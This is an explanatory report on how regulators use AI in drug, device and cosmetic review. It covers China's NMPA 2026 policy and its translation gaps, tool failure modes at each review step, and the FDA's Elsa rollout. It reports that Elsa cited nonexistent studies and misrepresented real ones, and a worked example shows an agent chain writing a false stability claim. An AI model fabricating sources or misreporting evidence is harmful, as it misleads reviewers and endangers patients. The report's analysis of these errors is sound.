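# AI-assisted drug review: how machine tools, human checking and a full record fit together

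## How a drug is reviewed, and China's three-part rule for using AI

In AI-assisted drug review, regulators use artificial intelligence (AI) to help examine applications to sell medicines, medical devices and cosmetics. The tools search the documents that companies submit, compare versions, point out gaps and draft summaries for the regulator's staff. In April 2026, China's regulator for all three product groups, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), published a national policy for this work, the Implementation Opinions on "Artificial Intelligence + Drug Regulation" (NMPA, 2026). The policy sets out a three-part rule in which AI tools assist, people check the tools' output, and every step leaves a record.

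How much each part can contribute depends on the review itself, which is a long sequence of quite different tasks.

### A new drug from submission to decision

A company that wants to sell a new drug submits a dossier, the full set of documents and data on the product. NMPA, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) accept the same basic layout, the Common Technical Document. Its five modules cover regional administrative papers, summaries, the drug's quality, laboratory and animal studies, and clinical trials. The dossier for a new medicine can run to tens of thousands of pages.

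The regulator's staff begin with a completeness check, confirming that the required documents are there, that forms and attachments agree, and that the files follow the prescribed format. They do not yet assess whether the drug works. If something is missing, the regulator asks the applicant for corrections or gives notice that it will not accept the application.

Regulators then divide the scientific assessment by discipline, and each reviewer writes and signs an assessment of one part of the dossier. Quality reviewers, mostly chemists and pharmacists, examine what the product contains, how the company makes it, whether batches match and how long it keeps. Toxicologists use the animal data to find the dose at which harm begins and how far below it the proposed human dose lies. Physicians examine who took part in the trials, how they benefited and what side effects they had. Statisticians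 check whether the company followed the analysis plan it made before seeing each trial's results, and how it accounted for patients who dropped out. FDA statisticians routinely rerun the main analyses from individual patient data, while European assessors have traditionally relied more on the applicant's own calculations.

These assessments depend on one another. If a chemist notices an impurity that forms as tablets age, a toxicologist has to judge whether the amount is harmful, and a physician has to judge whether it could have caused any side effect seen in the trials. The facts they need may be in three different modules, each written by a different team at the company.

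Reviewers send the applicant questions about almost every application. The applicant answers with explanations, new analyses or further data, which the reviewers check against the original dossier. In China the authorities also test samples in the laboratory and may inspect the factory and the trial sites. Senior staff then bring the signed assessments together and weigh the drug's benefits against its risks. The regulator can approve the drug, refuse it, or approve it on condition that the company supplies more evidence later. In the EU, the European Commission makes the final decision, based on EMA's opinion. Regulators then publish their reasons in varying detail. EMA issues a public assessment report on each new medicine, and FDA posts its reviewers' reports on newly approved drugs.

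In a recent Chinese case, the lung-cancer drug andamertinib entered clinical trials in 2020 and won conditional approval at the end of April 2026 after a priority review, as Xinhua reported in *China's drug innovation rises faster, with broader share in global market* (2026). Yuan Lijia, an NMPA official quoted by Xinhua, puts the normal review period at 200 working days and the priority period at 130. NMPA has admitted 629 applications to the priority procedure since 2020. The revised implementing regulations of the Drug Administration Law, 国务院's *中华人民共和国药品管理法实施条例* (2026), strengthened the legal basis for such fast tracks when they took effect on 15 May 2026.

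Most of the workload comes from drugs that are not innovative. NMPA approved 4,087 applications to market drugs in 2025, and only 76 were for innovative drugs, according to the regulator's figures cited by 季 and 闫 (2026) in *审评审批新政开路，加速引进临床急需境外已上市药品*. The two reporters add that shorter time limits place greater demands on the regulator's staffing and expertise.

### Devices and cosmetics

China sorts medical devices into three classes by risk and reviews riskier devices in more depth. The maker of a Class I device, such as a simple bandage, only files it with the city authority. In a filing, the company registers a low-risk product or a minor change, and the regulator mainly checks that the papers are complete. Provincial regulators review domestic Class II devices, such as blood pressure monitors. NMPA reviews all Class III devices, which include pacemakers and other implants, and imported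 Class II devices. The evidence also differs from that for drugs. Reviewers rely heavily on engineering tests, and a company can often use clinical data from an equivalent device instead of running its own trial.

A company must register special cosmetics, which include hair dyes, sunscreens, skin-whitening products and a few others, with NMPA before it can sell them. For ordinary cosmetics, such as moisturiser or shampoo, the company only files the product. When officials check a filing, they compare documents more than they weigh scientific evidence. NMPA's 2024 list of uses for AI, *药品监管人工智能典型应用场景清单*, describes what this check covers: whether the company has uploaded every file and filled in every section, whether the files match what it typed into the system, whether the packaging matches the draft label, and whether the test report matches the product's own standard.

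Each of those questions has a definite answer that a second person can verify in minutes. But two competent reviewers may read the same trial and disagree about whether a cancer drug's benefit outweighs its harm.

### Language models, retrieval and agents

Most of the new tools use language models. A language model is a large neural network trained on text until it predicts well which fragment of a word comes next. It takes an instruction, known as a prompt, and some material, and produces an answer fragment by fragment. Given part of a dossier, it can extract the ingredients, the intended use and the test results, or list how an applicant's later answers differ from its first submission.

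A model trained in this way generates text that is likely to follow what came before. That text is often true, but nothing in the process compares it with a source. Retrieval partly addresses this. Software first searches a fixed set of documents, such as the dossier and the regulator's guidelines, and passes what it finds to the model. The model answers from those passages, and a person can look them up. An agent is a language model set up to carry out several steps in turn and use other software. It might search the trial reports for serious side effects, count them in a statistics program, compare the count with the applicant's summary and draft a question about the difference. A mistake in the search then carries through to the count and the question.

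Two basic errors matter in a review. A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is a statement or citation that the model produces but no source supports. An omission is a relevant fact in the dossier that the output leaves out. Suppose a drug injured the livers of three patients in a trial, and a table deep in the clinical module records this. A summary would contain a fabrication if it cited a reassuring rat study that the company never ran, and an omission if it described the trial correctly but left out the three patients. A reader can expose the invented study by looking for it, but can find the missing patients only by going back to the dossier, because nothing in the summary points to them. Retrieval makes fabrication less likely, but it can cause an omission when the search misses the right table.

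### What the Opinions lay down

NMPA dated the Opinions 11 March 2026 and published them on 2 April. LexisNexis' *NMPA Issues Implementation Opinions on "Artificial Intelligence + Drug Regulation"* (2026) outlines their four parts: general requirements, seven directions for the use of AI, five tasks to build the foundations for it, and a closing part on implementation. NMPA addressed the Opinions to the provincial regulators and to its own departments and institutes, so they place few direct duties on companies. The consultancy Cisema's *China Launches National AI Roadmap for Pharmaceuticals, Medical Devices, & Cosmetics Supervision* (2026) treats them as a sign of long-term direction and notes that many of the measures remain general.

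Review and approval come first among the seven directions. NMPA lists seven tasks for language models and agents in this area: classifying products, assigning work, examining documents, retrieving knowledge, identifying problems, generating reports and issuing certificates. Provincial regulators are to start with four frequent kinds of work: reviews of Class II devices, filings of changes to drugs already on sale, filings of ordinary cosmetics, and licences to manufacture or distribute. The English version mentions "post-market changes for drugs" but omits the word for filing (备案), so the drug item looks broader than it is. The Chinese version covers only changes that a company files, which carry less risk than changes that need the regulator's approval.

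The same passage contains the three-part rule, 数智赋能、人工复核、全程留痕, which roughly means "data and intelligence lend capability, people re-check, the whole process leaves traces". NMPA applies the rule only to review and approval. The rule does not appear in the passage on inspections and law enforcement, where NMPA says it wants AI to generate documents and reports automatically.

In a later passage that applies to every use of AI in drug regulation, NMPA assigns AI a "supportive role" (辅助型定位). It tells regulators to define, for each large model and each assistive application, the limits of what staff may use it for and the 责任主体, the party responsible for it. The English version has only "responsibilities" here, which omits the requirement that an identifiable party answer for the tool. The Chinese term can mean an organisation or a person, and NMPA does not specify whether the responsible party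 is the reviewer who uses the tool, the reviewer's department or the unit that runs the software.

Cisema concludes that the policy does not point towards autonomous approvals, which is a fair reading of "supportive". However, the Opinions do not list any decisions that regulators may never leave to a tool, so what a tool may decide will depend on the limits regulators write for it. NMPA also wants a dedicated body to examine tools before deployment and a system for regulators to file their models and algorithms.

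### Re-checking a result and reviewing a dossier

The most important difference between the Chinese and English versions is in the rule's middle term, 人工复核. 人工 means "by people", and 复核 means to check again something that already has a result. NMPA's English version translates the term as "manual review", but the same passage also uses "review" for 审评, the scientific assessment of an application. An English reader will naturally conclude that people carry out the assessment themselves. Cisema's paraphrase, "human review", gives the same impression. NMPA notes at the end of the bilingual text that the Chinese version prevails where the two differ, so the rule requires people to re-check an existing result.

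Re-checking a machine's result is a narrower task than reviewing the dossier. Someone re-checking a summary asks whether each statement in it is right, so they would look for the invented rat study, fail to find it and strike it out. A reviewer of the dossier starts from the trial reports and asks what matters in them, and so might find the three patients with liver injury. Re-checking is a reasonable defence against fabrication but a weak one against omission, unless the checker also reads the source material independently.

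Even with the narrower word, the regulator must assess a drug before approving it, because the Opinions govern how staff use AI tools and do not change the law that requires the assessment. NMPA also makes the safety and efficacy of products the baseline for the whole mechanism. A reviewer could assess the full dossier and re-check the tool's output as an extra step. But the wording does not prevent a department short of time from substituting the re-check for part of the assessment. That substitution would matter little for an ordinary cosmetic, since the filing check already consists largely of comparing documents, but for a new drug it may mean that no one at the regulator has read part of the evidence.

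Elsewhere in Chinese drug regulation, 复核 (re-checking) can involve substantial work. Before a drug is approved, a laboratory may have to carry out 标准复核, which verifies the applicant's proposed quality standard. In January 2026 NMPA shortened the time limits for certain rare-disease drugs already available abroad. 季 and 闫 report that the limit for sample testing alone fell from 60 days to 40, and the limit for sample testing together with 标准复核 fell from 90 to 70. The re-check therefore adds 30 days under both the old and new limits. The Opinions don't define what a re-check of AI output must cover or how long it may take.

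### Records of decisions and codes on packs

The English version translates the last term of the formula, 全程留痕, as "full-process traceability". A few lines later, it uses the same phrase for tracking packs of medicine from the factory to the patient with a code on each pack. NMPA wants these codes on all products, with a database that links them to product barcodes and medical insurance codes. It also promotes a similar system of unique identifiers for devices.

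Chinese has separate words for the two ideas: 留痕 for the record of a review and 追溯 for the tracing of packs. A pack code helps an inspector find where a faulty batch went, but it doesn't record how a reviewer came to accept the drug. Traceability of a decision is the ability to reconstruct from records which tool, data and people produced each part of it. Taken literally, 留痕 is a weaker requirement. For example, a log may show that a reviewer opened an AI summary at 10:00 and approved it at 10:05, but not show which documents the model used.

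NMPA does use 追溯 (traceability) for one thing that affects decisions, the information a model relies on. The data developers use to train and adjust the model, and the knowledge bases it answers from, must be traceable throughout. If a tool applies an outdated guideline, this record could show how the guideline got into the knowledge base.

### The goals for 2030 and 2035

By 2030, NMPA wants the management system for AI in drug regulation essentially in place, along with high-quality datasets, language models built for this field, and AI agents. It also wants AI to be in effective use in review and approval, inspection, testing and public services by then. The goal for 2035 is a new pattern of drug safety governance. *'AI+Drug Regulation' Roadmap Unveiled* (Li, 2026) translates one of its features, 自主可控, as "autonomous and controllable". In Chinese policy the phrase refers to technology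 under domestic control, not to machines that act on their own, so Cisema's translation, "self-reliant", is closer. Neither goal has a numerical target, whether for review times, error rates or the share of applications in which staff use AI, so it will be hard to tell in 2030 whether NMPA has met the first.

Work on the policy continued through 2026. At a conference in September, NMPA's deputy head Lei Ping said that the overall design had largely taken shape and that further work would focus mainly on carrying out the Opinions (证券时报, *2026药品数智发展大会在重庆召开*, 2026). That month, the trade newspaper 中国医药报 reported that Anhui province had issued its own action plan (*安徽印发“人工智能+药品监管”行动方案*, 2026). On 19 October, NMPA held a meeting on the programme and called for a management mechanism that covers the full life of each AI application and that regulators keep revising (第一财经, *国家药监局召开“人工智能+药品监管”工作推进会*,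 2026).

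## What AI tools do at each step of a review

NMPA described much of this work almost two years before it issued the Opinions. On 18 June 2024 it published a list of 15 uses for AI as a reference for regulators, research institutes, technology firms and drug companies, according to the law firm Akin's *Typical AI Application Scenarios in Drug Administration* (2024). Only three of the 15 deal with applications: the formal check on arrival, assisted review, and the sorting of approval documents. The other twelve cover areas such as inspections, online sales and enquiries from the public. NMPA wrote mostly about what AI "can" do, so the list is a guide to the regulator's plans and doesn't show which tools were already running.

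### Classifying products and assigning work

In the Opinions, NMPA puts classification first. A classification tool compares the applicant's description of a product, including its intended use, its ingredients or parts and how it works, with the official catalogue and earlier rulings, then proposes a category. A language model suits the task because applicants describe the same thing in different words. Typically, it fails by proposing a plausible but wrong category for a product that resembles a familiar one but differs in one important detail. For example, a wound dressing that releases a drug needs different regulatory treatment from a plain dressing, even if the two descriptions are nearly identical. If the tool puts a device in too low a class, reviewers might not ask for the evidence that the right class requires.

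Regulators can also sort applications by risk within a category. South Africa's regulator and a software company built a tool called LEXI for generic medicines, which are copies of drugs already on sale. *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence proof-of-concept tool* (Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues, 2026) describes how LEXI scores each dossier on criteria such as how well the active ingredient dissolves and how complex the manufacturing is. Assessors can then concentrate on the riskier parts. In a test on 60 dossiers, LEXI rated four low-risk products as high-risk, an error that wastes some of the assessors' time, and one high-risk product as low-risk, which may leave a weak point unexamined.

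An assignment tool uses the product's class, the disciplines involved and the staff's current workload to propose a reviewer or a team. NMPA's 2024 list doesn't include this use for reviews, but it describes a similar one for inspections, in which software profiles inspections and inspectors and recommends whom to send. Simple rules can do most of the matching, but they fail when the profile leaves out something unusual. For example, they might assign an inhaler to a chemist who knows the drug but not the device that delivers it. A manager who knows the staff can usually spot such a mismatch at once.

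### Checking completeness

A completeness check is easiest when the dossier has a fixed electronic structure. In the eCTD, the electronic version of the Common Technical Document, the applicant puts each document in a prescribed folder under a prescribed name and adds an index that software can read. The index also shows when a new file replaces an earlier one. An ordinary program can then report any required documents that are missing.

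Without that structure, even this simple task can go wrong. Danks and colleagues also tested LEXI in Botswana, where the regulator had not yet introduced the eCTD. Across 30 dossiers, the name of one standard file, the "Quality Overall Summary", appeared in 11 irregular forms. LEXI did not handle the summaries module properly until the developer adapted the tool. A program that looks for the exact name will report a file as missing when its name is merely misspelt, an error a person would recognise.

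For drugs and devices, NMPA's list proposes a language model built on the relevant laws and regulations. It would examine the electronic application, give the specific basis for each item that fails, and draft the notice requesting corrections or refusing to accept the application. NMPA also wants the tool to compare the research data and make a preliminary assessment of whether they are genuine, which goes well beyond checking that the application is complete. Unlike a missing file, a suspicious pattern in trial data may have an innocent explanation, so an official would need to investigate it before including it in a notice.

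Software can check for missing documents reliably only if someone has written down what should be there. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested this with lists of acceptable answers from which the researchers had removed some entries. Models were far better at recognising wrong entries than at finding missing ones. Even GPT-5.1, the strongest model in the comparison, was no more likely to report a gap when entries were missing than when the list was complete. A regulator therefore does better to have a program check for each document on a fixed list and to use the language model for a narrower question, such as whether a file named "stability report" really contains one.

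### Extracting facts into fields

NMPA's entry on assisted review of drugs begins with extraction. The tool takes facts such as the ingredients, directions for use and test results from the application documents and enters them in a template. The entry covers drugs and cosmetics but not devices, although the Opinions include devices. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes device documents as unstructured, full of jargon and made up of several kinds of material, which is why researchers have usually extracted facts from them by hand.

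Most documents in a dossier are PDF files, which record where each character sits on a page but often not which characters form a table. The software first has to recover the text, which for a scanned page means recognising the characters in the image. It then works out the columns and headings, and which number belongs to which row. Small mistakes at this stage can change the meaning. For example, if a table shows 0.2 with a raised 1 for a footnote, the software may record 0.21.

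Such mistakes are easy to overlook when most of the page is right. In *ParseBench-2*, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 44 configurations of software that converts pages into text and data. For one page, a product output a made-up table of percentages. An earlier scoring method gave this output 98.6 out of 100, the same score as a correct conversion. When the researchers weighted errors by seriousness, its score fell to 58.7, while the correct version scored 100. The researchers work for LlamaIndex, whose product came first in their ranking, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. They also found that several products, in their default settings, described charts without extracting the data. This matters for a drug dossier, where a chart may show how long patients survived.

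Once the software has the text, each field it has to fill in needs an exact definition. A field called "serious side effects" could hold the number of events or the number of patients who had one, and a single patient may have several. *EviStreams* (2026), which presents a tool for extracting data from medical studies, found that the definition of the fields affected quality far more than the choice of model. *RegExtract* (2026) tested extraction from rules on PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, and found no model or style of prompt that was best for every field. A tool that does well on average may therefore still do poorly on the field a toxicologist needs.

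*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes software that runs a separate search for each field and gives the model only the relevant sections of a trial protocol, the plan for a trial. The model returns its answers in a fixed format, with references that a person can follow before approving the answers. The typical failure at this step is a real value in the wrong field, such as the placebo group's result in the drug column. Searching the dossier for the number will not expose this mistake, because the number does appear there, so the person also has to check the row and column headings.

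### Comparing two versions

Applicants often answer a question by resubmitting a whole document with only a few lines changed. NMPA wants tools to compare the new material with the original and point out the differences, so that reviewers don't have to reread unchanged text. It also suggests using tools to compare the studies a company submits after a conditional approval with the conditions the regulator set.

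An ordinary comparison program lines up the two texts and marks every insertion, deletion and replacement. If the company has changed the layout, an important change may be hard to find among hundreds of trivial ones. A language model can ignore the layout and group changes by meaning, but it may miss some of them.

Language models have had particular trouble finding deletions. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The best model averaged 71 on a 100-point measure that penalises both missed lines and false reports. Three of the models took a similar test with added lines, and they found nearly all the lines added to poems. The researchers suggest that a model works by relating parts of a text to one another, and a deleted line leaves no part to relate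 to. Scores rose considerably when they put a marker in each gap. Scores were lower when fewer lines were missing, and an amended dossier may well lack only one. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but an ordinary comparison program does not have this weakness.

Either method can compare only the text it receives. Suppose a company sells a tablet in a plastic bottle and wants a shelf life of 24 months. In damp conditions the tablet slowly forms an impurity, which is limited to 0.5%. The reviewer asks about a result close to the limit, and the company sends an amended stability table, which records tests on stored tablets. The new table contains three changes.

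| Place in the table | Original | Amended | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug content at 24 months | 96.1% | 97.4% | Found |
| Impurity at 24 months | 0.48% | 0.31% | Found |
| Footnote to the 24-month results | Stored in the bottle proposed for sale | Stored in the bottle proposed for sale, with a drying sachet added | Missed |

The reviewer sees only part of this. The screen shows the two versions side by side, with two pairs of numbers highlighted, a page link next to each and the message "2 differences found". The footnote is missing because the software dropped it while extracting the table. *Extraction of tabulated statistical results with tableParser* (2026) reports that tableParser, an existing program, recovers neither captions nor footnotes from PDF files.

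The software correctly compared the cells it had extracted. A reviewer who follows the links will find both new numbers on the page and may accept the result. But the impurity is lower in bottles with a drying sachet, and the company has not proposed to sell the tablets with one, so the new results no longer support the shelf life of the product under review. A reviewer who reads both pages, including the notes, could find this in a few minutes. The developer could make the error easier to find by comparing all the text on the page and marking any part the software left out.

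### Searching rules and past decisions

A search tool answers a reviewer's question by retrieving passages from a collection of guidelines or earlier decisions. The software first splits each document into passages. If it cuts after a set number of words, it may separate a rule from its exception. *RegGuard* (Yang, Bian and Tang, 2026) presents a tool for drug companies that instead divides texts by meaning and keeps related sections consistent even when they are far apart.

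The software then turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects receive similar lists. It does the same with the question and calculates how closely the two lists point in the same direction. For a question *q* and a passage *p*, a common measure is

similarity = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| × |*p*|)

The top line multiplies the numbers in the same position in each list and adds the results, and the bottom line removes the effect of how large the numbers are overall. If each list has two numbers, the question (2, 1) and the passage (4, 2) have a similarity of 1, the highest possible, while (2, 1) and (−1, 2) have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. Comparing them lets the software match "liver damage" with "hepatic injury", although the phrases have no word in common.

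However, similarity measures a passage's subject and not what the passage says about it. "The drug damaged the liver" and "the drug did not damage the liver" may receive very similar lists, and a withdrawn guideline can match a question as well as its replacement does. The tool therefore needs to record the date and status of each document. Many systems, including RegGuard, add a second model that examines the question together with each candidate passage and puts the passages in a better order. This takes longer, so the software does it only for the passages the first search found.

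The software keeps each passage's file name and page number and attaches them to the answer as a reference. The reference lets a person find the source quickly, but it doesn't prove that the source supports the answer. The passage may concern a different type of product, or a later page may contain an exception.

FDA staff loaded 711 guidance documents into a search tool and tested it with models available in 2023 (Proestel, Jeng and colleagues, 2025, *Semantic Search of FDA Guidance Documents Using Generative AI*). They traced the causes of 15 wrong or irrelevant answers. In three cases the software had misread a table, in four it had found the wrong document, and in another four it had found the wrong part of the right document. Three answers were poorly worded, and one was a fabrication. So 11 of the 15 errors arose before the language model started to write. Current models are much better,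 but no model can answer from a passage that the search did not find.

The search settings therefore matter a great deal. According to Danks and colleagues, LEXI extracts roughly 100 to 300 characters around a keyword, with more where needed, and its search returns the two closest passages. This keeps irrelevant text away from the model, but a footnote at the bottom of a long table could easily fall outside the extract.

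A search of past decisions may find an earlier drug with the same impurity, but the regulator may have accepted that impurity because patients took the drug for only a week. If the new drug is for daily use over many years, the earlier decision gives little support for accepting the impurity again.

### Flagging problems

A flagging tool compares the extracted facts and the text of the dossier with requirements and lists possible problems. Where a requirement is exact, an ordinary program can apply it and will give the same result every time. For example, it can check whether an impurity exceeds its limit or whether patient numbers match in two tables.

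Language models are less suited to such calculations. In an early test, LEXI's model had trouble calculating how much of a product was active ingredient. This led to a wrong risk score on another criterion, the margin between an effective and a harmful dose. Danks and colleagues recommend that the language model find the dose and strength in the text and a separate program do the arithmetic.

NMPA's list contains both kinds of check for cosmetics. Software can compare lists to find banned words on the packaging and ingredients missing from official databases. NMPA also wants software to assess the safety of fragrance ingredients and warn when a product claims more than the rules allow. These tasks require some interpretation. A phrase such as "wakes up tired skin" may be harmless advertising or a claim that needs evidence, depending on the rest of the label.

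Researchers have also tried language models on scientific guidance. *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Evaluating Regulatory Compliance of Drug Information* (Waikar, Bhat and Ramanathan, 2026) used retrieval to check the plan for a tuberculosis trial against FDA's guidance on statistics. *Large Language Models for Clinical Trial Protocol Assessments* (Shin, Bhat and Ramanathan, 2025) had GPT-4o act as a regulatory expert and assess the statistical plans of 15 trials and similar projects. ChatGPT and Grok then scored the assessments. Models can miss the same problems, so these scores are weak evidence of what an experienced statistician would have found.

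A flagging tool can raise so many false alarms that reviewers start to skip them. It can also miss a problem and give no warning, most likely when the company has left something out. *One note in three* (2026) reports a test in which a second model compared AI-written notes of doctors' appointments with transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, the checking models scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered content but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for missing content. Performance improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but it still found only part of the missing content.

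In the stability example, the amended impurity value of 0.31% is below the limit, so a rule that checks the limit doesn't flag it. If the software had kept the footnote, another rule could have compared the tested bottle with the one described in the packaging section and flagged the difference.

### Drafting questions and reports

A language model drafts questions and reports using the extracted facts, the flags and the passages from the search. A question to an applicant may be only a few lines long, and the typical error is to ask for something that is already in the dossier but that the search missed. This wastes the applicant's time and may delay the review. A report covers much more material, and the typical error is to leave out something important in a draft that reads smoothly.

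Several agents can carry out these steps in a chain. One extracts the tables, a second compares them with earlier versions, a third searches the guidelines and a fourth writes the draft. An agent often receives only the output of the one before it, not the original pages. In the Opinions, NMPA says it wants to build a mechanism for multiple agents to work together.

In the stability example, the drafting agent receives the two changed values, takes the description of the bottle from elsewhere in the dossier, and writes: "After 24 months in the bottle proposed for sale, the impurity remains below the limit, which supports the proposed shelf life." The number is correct and has a page reference, but the sentence is false because the tested tablets were stored with a drying sachet. An omission during extraction has become a false statement in the report. A second agent checking the draft would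 help only if it returned to the original pages, because the extracted table contains the same omission.

Even small error rates add up over several steps. If each of five steps is correct 98% of the time and errors are independent, all five will be correct in about 90% of cases (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). Real errors are not independent, and later steps catch some of them. If the software had recorded the impurity as 31% instead of 0.31%, a simple rule would have flagged it, but errors that look plausible are the most likely to reach the final draft.

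The last application task on NMPA's 2024 list comes after the decision, when software extracts the main details from approval documents and puts them in a standard form. A person then checks the result. The input is short and official, so this is one of the safer uses of extraction, but a wrong detail could still mislead staff who later rely on the record.

### How much reading a check requires

The effort needed to check an output depends more on the kind of statement being checked than on the technology. A person can confirm that a value appears in a table by looking at one page, but has to read both versions of a document to confirm that it contains no other changes.

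| Output | What a person has to read to check it |
|---|---|
| Proposed product class | The product description and the catalogue entries that might apply |
| Proposed reviewer | The subject of the application and the person's qualifications |
| "This document is missing" | The list of files, including any with irregular names |
| An extracted value | The page it came from, with headings and footnotes |
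| A list of changes | Both versions in full |
| An answer from a guideline | The cited passage, its exceptions and its current status |
| "No problems found" | All the material that the tool was supposed to examine |
| A benefit-risk summary | The main trial reports, the safety data and often the animal and quality data |

The same tool can therefore produce some outputs that are easy to check and others that are hard. Verifying a flag for a mismatch between two tables takes a minute, but verifying that the tool was right to flag nothing may take days. A suspected omission can also be hard to settle, because people have to agree that the missing fact was important enough to include. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that a panel checking suspected errors in clinical notes confirmed 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions.

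A benefit-risk summary is the hardest output to check. Suppose a tool writes that a cancer drug extended life by two months and that three patients suffered liver injury. A physician can verify both statements from two tables. But to judge whether the summary is fair, the physician also has to know whether patients had a tolerable quality of life during the extra months, whether other trials showed the same benefit, and whether the liver injuries became more frequent at higher doses. A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate. To detect this, the physician has to read nearly as much of the dossier as someone writing the summary from scratch, so the tool saves far less time here than when it lists missing files.

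## How the US FDA uses AI in its reviews

In 2025, FDA gave all its staff one general-purpose AI tool, Elsa, and largely left them to find uses for it, whereas NMPA listed tasks for AI and told provincial regulators which kinds of application to start with. Elsa runs on a language model. Employees can ask it to search, summarise, compare or draft, so the amount of checking its output needs varies from one request to the next.

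### From pilot to launch in 25 days

On 8 May 2025 FDA announced the end of a pilot in which its scientific reviewers had tried generative AI (Lenz, Baumhardt and Javitt, 2025, *A Chihuahua or a Muffin?*). In the announcement Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said the pilot had left him "blown away". He gave all of the agency's centres, which handle drugs, devices and other products, until 30 June to adopt the technology.

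Jinzhong Liu, a deputy director in the drug centre, said the AI tool let him do review tasks in minutes that used to take three days, according to RAPS's *FDA plans to roll out AI agency-wide for reviews*. He did not name the tasks in that statement or explain how anyone had checked the results. In *FDA Announces Completion of AI-Assisted Scientific Review Pilot*, lawyers at King & Spalding noted that the press release gave no assurance that the system would keep companies' information from the public, and asked how FDA would limit bias in the tools.

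FDA launched Elsa on 2 June (Morgan Lewis, *FDA's AI-Assisted Review*, 2025), four weeks before Makary's deadline. FDA announced it as a tool for reading, writing and summarising. For example, Elsa could summarise adverse events (harmful events that patients experience while taking a product) to support safety assessments, compare labels, and write code for databases used with laboratory and animal studies. The summaries are the hardest of these to check because they may leave out a case. FDA said staff were already using Elsa to speed up reviews of trial protocols, shorten scientific evaluations and choose which sites to inspect first.

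The device centre was meanwhile testing its own tool, CDRH-GPT, for complex submissions on products such as pacemakers and insulin pumps. *FDA AI tool slow to overcome shortcomings*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises a 3 June NBC News report in which two unnamed people said the tool had trouble with basic functions, including uploading documents and accepting questions. Those complaints concern a test version of a different product, so they are little evidence of how well Elsa works.

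### What staff reported about Elsa, and how FDA replied

The first accounts from users appeared two days after the launch. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, quoted several FDA officials, who spoke anonymously because they feared reprisals at work. Two high-level officials had asked Elsa who ran the agency. Its answer listed Robert Califf, Makary's predecessor, as the head and a lawyer who had left in 2021 as chief counsel. One of the two said Elsa was based on Anthropic's language model Claude and had public data only up to April 2024.

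One reviewer had a better experience. The reviewer uploaded test reports, asked Elsa questions about them, and had it compare them with international technical standards (ISO standards). The reviewer then checked the answers and found two minor mistakes.

The difference probably has more to do with what they asked than with who they were. The officials relied on what the model had learned in training, which was out of date. The reviewer gave it the documents to answer from, though this test was small and informal.

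Later that month, FDA officials said in a session at a drug-development conference that they had taken critical steps to ensure that Elsa did not hallucinate, according to RAPS's *FDA says Elsa can't hallucinate* (2025). Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's chief AI officer, was among the speakers.

On 23 July CNN published a report by Sarah Owermohle (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2025) that contradicted this. She had spoken to six current and former FDA employees, three of whom described Elsa as helpful for work such as writing up meetings, according to Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*. But three employees said that Elsa had cited nonexistent studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. "Anything that you don’t ..." one unnamed source told CNN. Elsa also lacked access to many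 of the documents that reviewers need to judge whether a product is safe and effective, according to a CNN summary carried by NBC Palm Springs (2025).

That lack of access may help explain the invented studies, but CNN's sources did not establish the cause. Misrepresenting a real study is a separate error that can occur even when the model has access to the study.

The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system* reports that Walsh, one of the FDA's leaders, acknowledged the problem and compared Elsa with other large language models. His admission is hard to reconcile with the assurance officials had given a month earlier. Makary, another FDA leader, said that staff did not have to use AI tools. That protects a reviewer who distrusts Elsa, but not an applicant or patient if another reviewer trusts it too much.

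None of these accounts supports an estimate of how often Elsa went wrong. The critics were few and anonymous, and the press reports give neither a count of errors nor the number of answers that staff had checked. Makary, Walsh and Liu spoke openly, but Makary and Walsh had launched the tool and Liu endorsed it in FDA's own publicity. Walsh's acknowledgement that Elsa could fabricate is the most reliable evidence, since he had every reason to deny the problem if he could. The accounts also describe Elsa as it was in mid-2025. FDA has changed versions several times since then, and language models in general have improved a great deal.

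### Agents for every employee

The FDA made AI agents available to all employees on 1 December 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA adopts agentic artificial intelligence*. The agents can use several models for a single task. The FDA listed their intended uses as managing meetings, reviewing products before they go on sale, validating reviews, monitoring products on the market, inspections and enforcement, and administration. It also invited staff to spend two months building their own agents and to demonstrate them at an internal event in January 2026.

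FDA did not explain what it meant by "review validation". An agent that compares a reviewer's finished report with the dossier could add a useful second check. But if the reviewer accepts one agent's draft because another agent compared it with the extracted data and found no problem, software has done much of the checking that FDA assigns to people.

According to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI to Assist Regulatory Reviews*, a spokesperson told the news site STAT that the agent tool was "exploratory" and that agents did not make regulatory decisions. Staff would review and validate all AI outputs before including them in any official regulatory action. The word "exploratory" is surprising because FDA had just offered the tool to its whole workforce for tasks that include reviewing new products. It may mean that few people had yet used agents for such work, but FDA gave no figures.

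More than 70% of FDA staff had used Elsa voluntarily by December, according to internal data that the agency cited in its announcement that month. The figure shows that the tool had spread widely, but it includes both someone who used Elsa to tidy up an email and someone who used it to analyse a trial. FDA did not break the figure down by task, centre or frequency of use.

### From uploaded files to the agency's own data

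Until 2026, reviewers who wanted Elsa to work on a dossier had to upload the relevant documents in each conversation. FDA's application data sat in more than 40 separate sources, systems and portals. On 6 May 2026, the agency announced that it had combined them in a platform called HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data) and released Elsa 4.0. *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* (Eglovitch, 2026) covers the presentation officials gave the next day at the Food and Drug Law Institute's annual meeting.

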